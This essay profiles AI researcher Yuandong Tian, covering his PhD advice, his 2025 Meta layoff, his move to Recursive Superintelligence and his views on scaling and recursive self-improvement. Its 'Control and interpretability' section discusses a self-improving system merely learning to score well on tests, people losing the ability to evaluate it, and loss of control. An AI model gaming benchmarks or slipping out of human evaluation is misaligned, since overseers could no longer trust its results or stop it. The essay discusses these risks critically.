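All this advice is based on one doctorate that went well. *Tips to Become a Better (Computer Science) Ph.D. Student* points out that most advice of this kind has the same weakness. That guide draws instead on conversations with more than five professors and three doctoral students at a 2019 workshop, which is a broader base, though the professors' own doctorates also worked out.

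Tian replies in the series itself that he left out detailed rules because people's situations differ and what suits him may not suit others. He says he wrote mainly to keep a record for himself, and would be glad if it also helped someone else. This is a fair defence of his working habits, but not of his general claims about Chinese papers or what reviewers want.

In 2021 Huanchen Zhang (张焕晨), an assistant professor at Tsinghua University who also has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, wrote a very different essay. It was his first post on Zhihu, and it survives in a WeChat copy that credits Zhihu as the original source. Zhang had met many excellent students who treated a doctorate as the natural next step, and he had seen doctoral students break down or end up with nothing to show. He therefore drew a decision tree to make applicants ask whether they should start at all.

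Zhang first asks whether the applicant loves research, and he tells people who have never tried it not to apply. He says graduates of Tsinghua's elite computer-science class can easily earn 500,000 to 600,000 yuan a year, and some earn one or two million. He puts the pay lost over a five- or six-year doctorate at many millions of yuan, perhaps ten million. At the lower salaries, the total before raises would be only 2.5 to 3.6 million, so his estimate is closer to what the top earners would lose. Tian never mentions this lost pay, which is large even at the lower salaries.

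Zhang also describes pressures that are mostly missing from Tian's account. Supervisors abroad can dismiss students, and this is especially true of young professors who have little funding and need results to keep their own jobs. Zhang found his fellow students even more frightening. One officemate worked more than 16 hours a day and had papers at two top conferences before Zhang had submitted his first. For two years Zhang expected to be dismissed. He thinks success in research also depends heavily on luck.

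Tian and Zhang agree that motivation matters most. Zhang says that research has no map or progress bar, and that students used to exams find this hard to bear. Tian's short daily list and written notes help with this by giving small signs of progress, though they can't show whether the whole project will work.

They differ more on who should apply. Zhang counts a fear of public speaking as a bad sign, though he accepts that training can help. That test would have given the young Tian a strong reason not to apply, yet he names speaking as one of the two things he learned most about from his supervisor. Zhang's questions are therefore more useful for understanding what a doctorate demands than for predicting who will succeed. Zhang also says that his claims come from his own experience and may not apply outside computer science.

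In his 2013 advice, Tian assumes that skills built slowly will keep their value for decades. DeepTech深科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026), a report on a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, discusses whether someone who expects artificial general intelligence within three years should still spend years on a doctorate and a postdoc before applying for a university job. Tian returned to careers in his 2026 interview, but there is no known later Zhihu text in which he revises the series, except possibly the undated 求道之人，不问寒暑.

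## What does he say about industry laboratories and the future of AI, and how do his X posts differ?

Meta laid Tian off twelve years after he warned students that no company job is permanent. Two Chinese-language interviews with Silicon Valley 101, from November 2025 and June 2026, are the best record of his views on the industry since the layoff.

### Leaving Meta

On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI unit, saying it wanted to move faster. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that Alexandr Wang, who led the unit, told staff in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision and that each person would have "more scope and impact". The cuts spared TBD Lab, a new group that included many of Meta's highly paid recent hires.

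In the November interview, Tian emphasised a shortage of computing power, which he said had caused conflicts inside the company once language models became a major focus (The Star, *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher*, 2025).

Both accounts could be true. Teams that compete for processors may also be slow to agree, and cutting researchers leaves more processors for the rest. But Wang implied in his memo that Meta had too many people, while Tian implied that it had too little hardware for the work it had taken on. Neither man was neutral, since Wang was justifying the cuts and Tian had just lost his job. Tian was well placed to see a shortage because he was a director at FAIR. Figures for FAIR's share of Meta's processors before and after the shift to language models would show how severe the shortage was.

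On X he was more personal. Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* quotes him as saying that it was embarrassing to admit being laid off, but that he "might be the least scared person". Longport's English reads like a translation from Chinese, so these may not be his exact words. He had good reason to be calm. He later recalled that his phone was "exploding" with messages from late October to early November, and that he couldn't answer them all.

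Longport also reports speculation about why he lost his job. Some people suspected rivalry involving TBD Lab. Others thought the dismissed teams were taking the blame for the poor performance of Llama 4, Meta's 2025 language model, and for Meta's failure to build an open reasoning model on its predecessor, Llama 3. One critic pointed out that DeepSeek had shown how to do this in the paper on its R1 model. These are outsiders' guesses, not Meta's stated reason or Tian's own account of Llama 4.

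### Joining a small laboratory

Tian said in June that he had more or less decided to join Recursive Superintelligence by the time of the November interview, in a conversation republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室*, 2026). He had told the November interviewer that he wanted a job combining engineering with frontier research. In June he admitted that he had already known roughly where that job would be but couldn't say so. His doubts about the large laboratories' methods may well have been sincere, but he expressed them when he was about to join a competitor.

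Tian wanted a new experience, and he was also betting on small teams because he had seen large ones suffer from all kinds of problems. Wang made a similar argument in his memo, so Tian and the company that dismissed him seem to agree that large teams have drawbacks.

Recursive had about 25 people in June and planned to grow to 40. Tian says its eight co-founders work well together because their expertise differs. Richard Socher, the chief executive, founded MetaMind, an AI company that Salesforce bought. Jeff Clune has spent a decade on open-ended AI agents, which keep generating new problems and solutions, and Josh Tobin led agent research at OpenAI. Tian works with Caiming Xiong (熊蔡明), formerly of Salesforce, on building models and on post-training, the training a model gets after learning from large amounts of text. They also work on the software that lets a model act as an agent, for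 example by running programs.

The founders settle disagreements by discussion, which Tian describes as fairly democratic and smooth so far. But he said this only about a month after the launch, and the eight founders may find it harder to agree once they have to decide which projects to drop.

The company raised $650 million, about $26 million for each person working there in June. Its backers include the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI that improves* (2026). When asked why investors would pay so much for a company without a product, Tian said that the best investors look mainly at people, because AI changes so quickly that a plan can be out of date in two months and a team's ability to react matters more. That is a reasonable way to choose a start-up, but it means the valuation reflects a judgement of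 the founders' records and is weak evidence that their method works.

Small teams also face the shortage that Tian described at Meta. In July, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would run its automated research system on Amazon's cloud under a multi-year agreement worth $410 million, equal to 63% of the money raised in the first round. A large laboratory can spread such costs over products that already earn money, and it can learn from customers' use of those products where its models fail. Recursive launched without that data. Its advantage would have to come from using each processor better or from trying ideas that larger companies neglect.

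Tian seems to be counting partly on the second. In the editors' summary of the June interview, large companies follow the same fashions while small ones pursue frontier work that the large ones have no time for. That description fits recursive self-improvement poorly in 2026. According to 网易's introduction to the same interview, Anthropic called on the leading laboratories on 5 June to prepare a coordinated, verifiable way to slow down when AI starts to speed up its own development. OpenAI had also publicly discussed the risks. By October, Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance had all published work in this direction, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026). Recursive is therefore competing with large companies on a problem they also consider central.

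### Language models as a "pessimistic future"

Tian's best-known remark from the November interview is LLM是悲观的未来, literally "large language models are a pessimistic future". This wording is how the host of Silicon Valley 101 recalled the remark in June. Out of context, it could mean that language models have poor prospects, or that a future built on them would be bleak.

His reported doubts about scaling laws make the second reading more likely. Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as its makers increase its size, data and computing power. The improvement is fairly predictable, but each further step takes many times more resources than the last. For illustration, if error fell by 10% whenever computing power rose tenfold, halving the error would take nearly four million times as much computing power. Someone who thinks this is the only way forward has reason to be gloomy even if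 every prediction comes true.

In June he made a similar argument. According to the editors' summary, he said that adding computing power alone can't sustain progress, and that companies will increasingly compete on new model architectures. He seems pessimistic about that one way of improving language models, but he evidently hasn't given up on them, since post-training and agent software are both ways of getting more out of them.

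David Silver, a central figure in AlphaGo, founded a rival company, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Tian says it aims to leave language models behind and rely purely on reinforcement learning. According to the summary, what a model learned in pretraining limits how far this route can go. The wording is too brief to be sure what he meant, but he seems to doubt that a system can get very far without first learning from what people have written. He had a similar doubt in 2016 about learning Go without human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which Silver helped build, proved him wrong. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so success there is limited evidence that the same approach would work for research or conversation.

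Language models may also improve in ways that don't depend only on more hardware. 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic made its call in June because AI was speeding up its own development at an astonishing rate. If that is right, better research matters as well as computing power. This fits Tian's objection to scaling alone, but it makes the word "pessimistic" look premature.

### Using AI to do AI research

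Tian defines recursive self-improvement as using AI to improve parts of its own development, then using the stronger AI to repeat the process. He wants to build a system that takes in computing power and produces new knowledge. He says people are a bottleneck because they have to eat, sleep and rest.

He expects AI to take over tedious, repetitive research work first, and is certain it can. After that, it would have to find important new ideas by itself. He hopes that systems now able to do an undergraduate's work will reach the level of a master's student, then a doctoral student and finally a researcher. In June he rated the technology at only 1 or 2 on a scale of 10. He added that each advance would be useful even if the project didn't fully succeed.

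Anthropic's statement is consistent with the first part of this forecast, though it is the company's own description, not an outside measurement. If it is accurate, large laboratories are already gaining from the method without Recursive's small team.

The second part is less certain. According to 虎嗅网, by October 2026 no company had produced an improved system that went on to make better improvements of its own.

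Recursive's progress is in dispute. When the company announced its deal with Amazon, Socher said its system had already shown it could "outperform years of human optimization". Less than three months later, 虎嗅网 wrote that the company had not produced a verifiable result. They could both be right if the system did well on a narrow task. Improving one piece of code more than people had would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that the system could keep improving itself. Published code and an independent test would help settle the dispute.

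### Control and interpretability

The June interviewer pressed Tian several times on safety. She asked how anyone would know whether a system had become more capable or had only learned to score well on a test. He said he hoped for real ability, and that benchmarks were superficial compared with whether the AI could complete valuable work. His answer gives a goal but not a way for a laboratory to tell the two apart during training.

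She also asked whether people could still judge a system that designed its own experiments and assessed the results. Tian replied that AI had not yet reached human standards of evaluation, so people could still judge it for now. He expects many judgements to become subjective later. Programmers, for example, already disagree about how to organise code, and each may have a point. He thinks evaluation may shift from benchmarks to whether the final product is useful and satisfying.

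This works better for style than for safety. Two programmers may reasonably disagree about how to divide a program into modules, but a hidden security flaw is a problem even if the user is satisfied. People who wait for the final product could also find a problem only after the system has acted on it.

For safety, Tian relies mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He argues that researchers who understand a model's internal workings can roughly predict what threats it may pose. He also thinks interpretability could reduce wasted computing power by letting researchers judge a model earlier. Training can take thousands or tens of thousands of processors, and researchers who don't understand the model may have to wait until the end to find out whether it is any good.

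He returned to the same idea when she asked where the line is between a discovery beyond human expectations and a loss of control. If people can see what a system has found and inspect how it works inside, he said, they can tell whether it has crossed that line or only discovered something new.

The plan depends on researchers reading a model's internal states correctly, which Tian's own field shows can be hard. In his work on latent reasoning, a pattern in small models that had looked like a search turned out not to be evidence of one. Interpretability would have to work on much larger systems, and if those systems also reasoned in hidden states, researchers would have no written steps to check their readings against. Even with a reliable warning, someone would still need the authority and the means to stop the system. In his answers about interpretability, Tian doesn't say how likely he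 thinks a catastrophe is, or whether he would support a slowdown like the one Anthropic wanted to prepare for.

### Fish in shrinking water

Tian is gloomier about jobs at large technology companies. In their introduction to the June interview, the editors report that he compared people who keep moving between such companies to a fish that keeps jumping out of its tank as the water runs low. Their summary puts the fish in a drying puddle instead, so the editors may have changed the image. Either way, another jump doesn't help for long. The fish has to evolve, or in his words become a "four-dimensional creature" (四维生物), presumably one that can escape in a direction the others can't.

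His reason, as 虎嗅网 summarises it, is that AI can already do most of the work of Level 4 and Level 5 engineers. On the scales many large American technology companies use, Level 4 engineers have some experience and Level 5 engineers are senior. He expects companies' demand for staff to fall faster over the next three to five years. He advises people to stop being a screw in someone else's machine and find their own direction to explore.

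In July he also spoke about the layoffs to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. 沈 (2026) reported on that interview in *Meta前AI大神揭內幕！矽谷裁員潮燒 2026上半年逾13萬工程師失業* and wrote that more than 130,000 engineers lost their jobs in the first half of the year. That total fits Tian's forecast but can't show how many of those jobs AI replaced, since companies also lay people off to save money or change direction. Meta said its 2025 layoffs were meant to speed up decisions.

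The advice is also easier for Tian to follow than for most engineers, because companies were already competing to hire him when he left his job. Someone with a mortgage and no offers may have to take the next job at a large company while looking for a direction. His 2013 advice to let a new interest grow slowly alongside a job would suit that person better, if the job lasts long enough.

### X and Zhihu

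A fair comparison of the two platforms needs an X post and a Zhihu text on the same subject. For Tian's departure from Meta, the Zhihu text would be his review of the year, 2025年终总结, but it is missing. Without it, there is no sound basis for saying whether he was franker on Zhihu or what he told only his Chinese readers.

The November interview is the nearest substitute in Chinese. On X he wrote briefly about how it felt to be laid off, for followers who already knew the news, while in the interview he had time to explain the conflicts over computing power to viewers who had never worked at Meta. The interview was not more candid in every respect, since he was keeping quiet about his next job. The Star also brought his explanation to English readers within two days, so language did not separate his audiences very much.

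Comparing how he announces a paper on each site would require an X thread and a Zhihu explanation of the same paper, and both are missing. *Reasoning by Superposition* would be a good test because its central idea fits in a short post, while its mathematics needs an article. The two posts would show whether he gave Chinese readers the construction itself or only the analogy with quantum mechanics, and whether he told either audience about the awkward earlier result that Coconut's training schedule accounted for nearly all of its gain on ProsQA.
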